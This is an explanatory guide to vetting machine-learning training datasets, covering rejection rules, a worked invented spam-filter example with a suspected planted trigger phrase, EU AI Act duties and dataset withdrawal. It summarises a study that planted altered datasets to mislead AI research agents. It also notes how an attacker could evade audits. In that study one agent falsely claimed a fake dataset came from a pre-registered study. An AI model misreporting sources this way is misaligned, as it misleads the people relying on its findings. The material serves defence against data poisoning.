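Whether to accept a dataset depends on what the model will do, so the developer should write down the intended use and the acceptable limits before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer who has spent two weeks on a dataset will be tempted to decide that 8% wrong labels is acceptable.

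### Faults that should end the matter

Some faults can be fixed, but others justify rejecting a dataset however good the rest of it is, because no work on the files can remove them. If nobody knows where a table of patients came from, as with the Kaggle stroke and diabetes data, correcting its labels won't show that the patients exist. If a developer has no hash, signature or trusted copy to compare the files with, everything they learned about the maintainers may apply to different files from the ones they have.

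| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Unknown origin, and the model will influence medical care, credit or policing | Reject |
| No way to verify the copy | Reject, unless the maintainers can supply a copy that the developer can verify |
| Labels that nobody had the information to assign, such as autism diagnoses for photographs found online | Reject |
| Signs of planting, and no way to separate the suspect source from the rest | Reject |
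| Signs of planting in a source that the developer can separate | Reject that source and recheck the others |
| Duplicates, impossible values or wrong labels that follow a pattern | Repair, then check a new random sample |
| Too few records of one class or group | Collect more, or restrict the use to the groups the data cover |
| Unknown origin, and the use is teaching or comparing methods | Restrict to that use |
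| An estimate too rough to show which side of the limit the true figure is on | Inspect more records |

Reviewers often check too few records to tell whether the labels meet the limit. Suppose the limit is 5% wrong labels, and reviewers find 12 errors in 300 records. The estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 6%. If they check 2,000 records and still find 4%, the range narrows to 3.1% to 4.9%, and the labels pass. That is nearly seven times as much work, so correcting the labels or finding another dataset may take less effort.

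It makes sense to start with the checks that could settle the decision on their own. Asking a hospital whether it took part in a study takes one email, while reviewing 864 labels can take days.

Developers sometimes defend a doubtful dataset by saying that no better one exists. The argument is reasonable for an office spam filter, since the firm can test the filter on its own mail and switch it off if it does badly. It is much weaker in medicine, because patients already receive some form of care and a model built on invented records could make that care worse.

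### Why a total score can hide a fatal fault

A good result on one check doesn't always make up for a bad result on another. This is the problem with the simpler approach of scoring each check out of ten and accepting any dataset that averages at least 7. A larger dataset can make up for a few more random label errors, but a matching hash can't make up for an unknown origin, because it shows only that the developer has an exact copy of an untraceable file.

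Suppose a table of patients scores 0 for origin and 10 on each of five other checks. Its average is 50/6, or 8.3. Giving origin double weight lowers the average to 50/7, or 7.1, which is still a pass. A zero on one check can fail an otherwise perfect dataset only if

weight of that check / total weight > 1 − (pass mark / 10)

With a pass mark of 7 out of 10, failing a single check is enough to reject a dataset only if that check carries more than 30% of the total weight. At most three checks can carry that much, so if there are four kinds of fatal fault, a dataset with at least one of them could still pass. A pass mark of 9 would allow up to nine such checks, but it would also reject many datasets with minor, easily repaired faults.

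It is safer to apply the rules for rejection first. Scores can then help a developer choose between datasets that have passed them.

### An invented dataset, from first check to decision

The OfficeMail dataset and all the figures in this example are invented. The firm with the spam filter wants to train on OfficeMail's 50,000 emails. Staff can recover blocked messages, so a mistake would be annoying but rarely serious. Before starting, the firm decides that it needs independent confirmation of who collected the data, files that match the collector's hashes, and no more than 3% wrong labels. It will also reject any source with an unexplained link between a contributor and a possible trigger.

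The firm first finds OfficeMail on a hosting site, under an account it doesn't recognise. It searches for some of the subject lines and finds a university lab, whose 2024 paper describes how 60 employees of three companies donated and labelled their mail. One of the companies confirms this. The hash of the uploader's file doesn't match the lab's, so the firm discards the file and downloads the data from the lab.

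The lab's release notes show that OfficeMail has two parts, the original 46,000 emails and another 4,000 that the lab let the public add in 2025. Since different people could alter each part, the firm checks them separately.

| Check | Original release | Public additions |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Lab, paper and one company's confirmation | Lab's log of accounts and dates |
| Contributors | 60 employees known to the lab | 31 unidentified accounts, and one maintainer who reads only subject lines |
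| Copy | Matches the lab's hash | Matches the lab's hash |
| Relevance | 6 of 300 are forum posts | All 300 belong |
| Labels | 43 of 864 wrong | 2 of 300 wrong |
| Class balance | About 20% spam at each company | 20% spam overall, but none in one account's 300 emails |
| Planted samples | Nothing suspicious | One odd sentence in 90 legitimate emails, 88 of them from that account |

The firm can repair the faults in the original release. The forum posts have no email headers, so a program finds and removes all 1,000 of them before the firm checks the labels. The label error rate is 5%, with a range of 3.5% to 6.4%, which is over the limit, but 31 of the 43 errors are newsletters labelled "spam". A program lists the 2,400 emails labelled "spam" that contain an unsubscribe link. Staff read them in two days and correct 1,600 labels. In a new random sample of 864, 12 labels are wrong, which gives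 a range of 0.6% to 2.2% for the error rate.

The public additions have better labels and no irrelevant records, but it is worrying that one account's 300 emails include no spam, when about 60 would be spam at the usual rate. The firm trains one filter with the additions and one without, then tests both on 200 spam emails from its own inboxes, after adding the odd sentence from the account's emails to each. The filter trained with the additions lets 140 through, and the other lets 12 through. The sentence may be an innocent email signature, but neither the account holder nor the maintainer replies to the firm's questions.

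The firm can reject the additions without proving an attack. It rejects all 4,000, not just the 300 from one account, because the other 30 accounts went through the same weak review and one person could control several of them. This removes 8% of the data. If the firm had averaged the scores, the additions would have passed with 7.1, based on marks of 7 for origin, 5 for contributors, 10 each for copy, relevance and labels, 6 for balance and 2 for planted samples.

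The firm's written decision is short:

The firm accepts the original 2024 release of OfficeMail for training its office spam filter, after removing 1,000 forum posts and correcting 1,600 labels. It rejects the 4,000 public additions because training on one account's emails made a test filter let spam through, and nobody has explained why. The firm will set the filter's cut-off on its own mail, where 5% of messages are spam. It will not use this data for a filter that deletes messages permanently. The checks could have missed emails planted by one of the 60 donors. The IT manager made this decision on 12 October 2026 and will review it after any new release, or within a year.

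The sentence about the donors matters because a later reader might otherwise take "accepted" to mean "free of poison".

### A controlled test of combined checks

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested whether a set of checks could stop AI agents from relying on altered data. The agents searched for datasets, analysed them and wrote up the results with little supervision. The researchers downloaded real data on five topics, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They made two altered versions for each topic, one to contradict what the original showed and one to exaggerate it. For example, a dataset on traffic stops in Philadelphia ended in 2018, so they added invented stops up to 2024 that showed a false trend. They gave every altered version a misleading description.

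They uploaded these files to GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. They kept the files private to avoid misleading anyone else, but made them look public to the agents. The team tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with three versions of each research request, none of which mentioned a dataset. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

The agents downloaded the altered data in 84% of runs. In 49.56% of runs, the altered data affected the results and the agent raised no caveat, which counted as full success for the attack. Agents noticed a problem in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they blamed an honest error in method or reporting. One agent falsely claimed that an altered dataset came from a pre-registered study. Some agents criticised the genuine dataset for flaws alleged in the altered one's description.

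Wording the request more critically reduced the attack's success but did not reliably improve detection. With the most critical wording, agents downloaded the altered data in 77% of runs, down from 91%, so part of the drop in the attack's success came from agents not finding the file rather than from caution.

A second set of 450 runs compared three conditions, with 150 runs each. The first used the simplest request. The second added instructions to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The third also had the agents audit the dataset by looking for credible papers that used it, examining its stars and downloads, calculating simple statistics, comparing it with related datasets, and considering whether someone had manipulated it.

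| Condition | Altered data affected the results, with or without a caveat | Agent noticed a problem | Agent used the altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 77.33% | 8.0% | 86.0% |
| Critical scientist | 55.33% | 30.67% | 80.7% |
| Critical scientist and audit | 8.67% | 77.33% | 40.0% |

The attack fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs with the critical persona and in none of the 150 runs with the audit. This is a large improvement, though the audit result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, even if every run was independent. In 13 of the audited runs, altered data still affected the results, but the agent raised a caveat or noticed a problem.

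The agents noticed a problem in 116 of the 150 audited runs and used the altered data in 60, so they did both in at least 26 runs (116 + 60 − 150). A warning may have little effect unless the developer has decided in advance how to respond to it.

The score for comparison with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk verdict. Gyevnár and colleagues used a statistical model to measure how strongly each check's score changed the odds of that verdict. The odds ratio was about 648 for the comparison, 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for published papers and 30 for signs of popularity. The warning about manipulation was not among the strongest predictors, though it may have made the agents more suspicious in general.

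These ratios show which checks the agents relied on, but not necessarily which ones best distinguish altered data from genuine data, because the same agents gave both the scores and the verdicts. The team also didn't remove one check at a time to see how much worse the audit became.

The audit recommended against a genuine dataset in three cases, a false alarm rate of 2%. Those datasets did have statistical anomalies, but the researchers attribute the false alarms to how the agents combined the five results into a single recommendation. Combining scores badly can therefore cause false alarms as well as hide serious faults.

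Agents also varied in what they caught. When the team counted a dataset as flagged if any of the three agents noticed a problem, detection under the audit rose by almost 19 percentage points. Having two people audit a dataset separately might help for the same reason, but would probably also produce more false alarms.

The experiment tested data analysis, not model training. Its altered tables were meant to change an overall trend, and comparing them with another dataset can expose that kind of change. A few dozen planted emails, by contrast, would barely change any average, and even specialised screens can miss them. All the data were in tables and covered social questions on which experts often disagree. A language model judged the outcomes, though its judgments largely matched a person's on a 10% sample.

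The attacker also didn't adapt to the audit, since the team changed nothing else in the experiment when it added the checks. An attacker who knew about the audit could keep the statistics plausible, buy stars and upload a second false dataset that agreed with the first. The results show that a simple audit can stop an attacker who doesn't expect one. This is useful because most of these agents checked very little without an audit.

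### What government agencies recommend, and what a small team can do

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand published guidance on securing AI data. The guidance is mainly for organisations such as defence contractors, government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, but a small team can follow some of it without spending much.

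| Recommendation | What a small team can do |
|---|---|
| Use authoritative sources where possible | Prefer the collector's own release to a copy |
| Keep a signed record of changes that nobody can secretly edit | Log every change, and have someone outside the project keep the hashes |
| Require suppliers to certify their data | Put it in the contract when buying data |
| Trust web data only when many sites agree | Use it for a few important claims, counting separate owners |
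| Avoid web crawls without the means to vet them | Choose a smaller dataset |

The agencies want the record of changes to be append-only, so that people can add entries but never alter old ones. A small team can get much of the benefit without special software by having a colleague in another department keep a dated list of file hashes. If the person who prepares the data later replaces a file and its hash, the team can detect the change by checking the new hash against the colleague's list.

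Agreement between websites is harder to use. The agencies give the example of trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites. But this rule discards most rare material, and an attacker can publish the same false story on hundreds of sites, as the Pravda network did. Sites with the same owner should therefore count as one source.

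The advice on web crawls is the easiest to follow because it only requires leaving the data out. But a small team that fine-tunes a language model still depends on the web crawl its original developer trained it on. The agencies recommend asking that developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data.

That certificate offers limited assurance because it covers only what the supplier knows about, so a supplier who never looked for poison can sign it honestly. The agencies also ask dataset curators to certify, but only to the best of their ability, that a release contains nothing malicious or inaccurate. They acknowledge that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" and say that suppliers would ideally provide test results showing how well their filtering works.

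A useful certificate names the exact version of the dataset, describes the checks and their results, and commits the supplier to report any fault found later. It deserves more trust if the supplier would have to pay for a false statement. A certificate from an anonymous uploader adds almost no assurance, because nobody can hold the uploader accountable.

A developer shouldn't count on extra clean data to neutralize a backdoor. The agencies say that adding clean data can make a model more robust when there are only a few poisoned examples, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggested otherwise.

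### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is anyone who develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The office spam filter would not normally be high-risk, but systems for choosing job applicants or identifying people remotely by their faces generally are.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page covers much of the same ground as the checks above. Providers must have suitable practices for:

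- how they collected the data and where it came from, including the original purpose of any personal data;
- labelling, cleaning, updating and combining the data;
- what they assume the data measure;
- whether they have enough suitable data, and how they will deal with gaps;
- finding and reducing biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights.

Article 10 also requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must reflect where and how people will use the system. A combination of datasets can meet these standards even if no single one does. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a provider has to choose a limit and be able to defend it. A provider who can't say where the data came from would find it hard to comply.

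According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't require a particular method or proof that no poisoned data remains, which would be impossible to provide.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification. For AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

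The regulation does little to help a provider get answers from an uploader. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider. However, the rule exempts anyone who publishes tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, under a free and open-source licence. This exemption probably covers many free datasets, although its wording doesn't mention them. The provider would then still have to account for the data without any right to the uploader's records.

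### The record to keep

The European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) lists what providers of high-risk systems must document about their training data, where relevant. This includes its provenance, scope and main characteristics, how they obtained and selected it, and how they labelled and cleaned it. Small companies will be able to use a simplified form. Even a developer with no legal duty needs most of this information to repeat a check or remove a bad source. A practical record contains:

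- the dataset's address, version, download date and hashes, with a stored copy if the licence and the law allow it;
- the evidence of its origin, including emails from collectors and saved copies of web pages that may disappear;
- the limits chosen in advance, the seed for each random sample, and every reviewer's answers;
- each change to the data, with the original values and the name of the person who made it;
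- a source identifier for every record, which stays with it when datasets are merged;
- a list of every model trained on the data, and every later model built from one of those;
- the decision, its reasons, the permitted uses and the person responsible.

Source identifiers and the list of models trained on the data are easy to neglect, because nobody needs them until something goes wrong. Without them, a developer who learns that one source was bad may have to discard the whole training set and every model that may have been trained on it.

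### When to check again

A decision to accept a dataset applies to one version and one use. If the firm wanted to use OfficeMail in a filter that deletes messages permanently, it would need a new decision even though the files were the same, because a mistake would do much more harm. A new release also needs its own check, which can concentrate on what has changed. Data downloaded again from a list of links needs a new check too, even if the list is identical.

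The developer should also re-examine the dataset if a maintainer hands over control, a journal retracts a paper based on the data, or another user reports a fault. The developer may not be notified of these events, so someone should be responsible for checking the dataset's page and searching for its name every few months.

The NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies recommend checking data whenever new records or user feedback enter a model, and verifying the stored data's certificate before each training run. If verification fails, the developer should stop the run and audit the whole database.

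Changes in the finished model's behaviour can also prompt a check of the dataset. The agencies say that a slow decline in accuracy usually means the world has changed since the developer collected the data, while a sudden change is more likely to be an attack. This is a sensible first guess, but a backdoor may cause neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger. If one fraudulent email gets through an otherwise accurate filter, the firm should look for unusual phrases in it and search the training data for them.

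### Withdrawing a dataset

Deleting a bad dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer first has to stop any training that uses the data, then find every affected model in the record, including models built on those models. Merged datasets and synthetic data generated from the bad dataset may contain the same examples.

The next decision is whether to keep using each model during the investigation. A spam filter with slightly more errors than expected can probably stay in use for a week. A medical model trained on data of doubtful origin should be taken out of use, as should any model with a suspected backdoor that could cause serious harm. An earlier model trained without the data is often the quickest replacement, so it helps to keep one ready.

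The developer then trains a new model without the bad source and repeats the tests. Training the existing model further on clean data is a poor substitute, since in experiments by Souly and colleagues this weakened a planted behaviour only slowly. If retraining a large model costs too much, the developer may have to restrict what the existing model can do or replace it with another company's model.

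The developer should keep a locked copy of the withdrawn data as evidence, unless the law forbids possessing it, as with the abuse images linked from LAION-5B. The developer should also tell anyone who received the data, or a model trained on it, which versions are affected and why the data was withdrawn. If the developer had republished the dataset, they should post the same details on its old page.

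Suppose that in 2027 OfficeMail's lab announces that one of the three companies had labelled its mail with faulty software instead of asking its staff to do it. The firm checks its record and finds that 15,000 of its 45,000 training emails came from that company, and that only the current filter was trained on them. The firm goes back to its previous filter the same day and trains a new one on the other 30,000 emails. Staff then search the blocked mail from the past few months for customers' orders, because replacing the filter doesn't recover messages it has already blocked.
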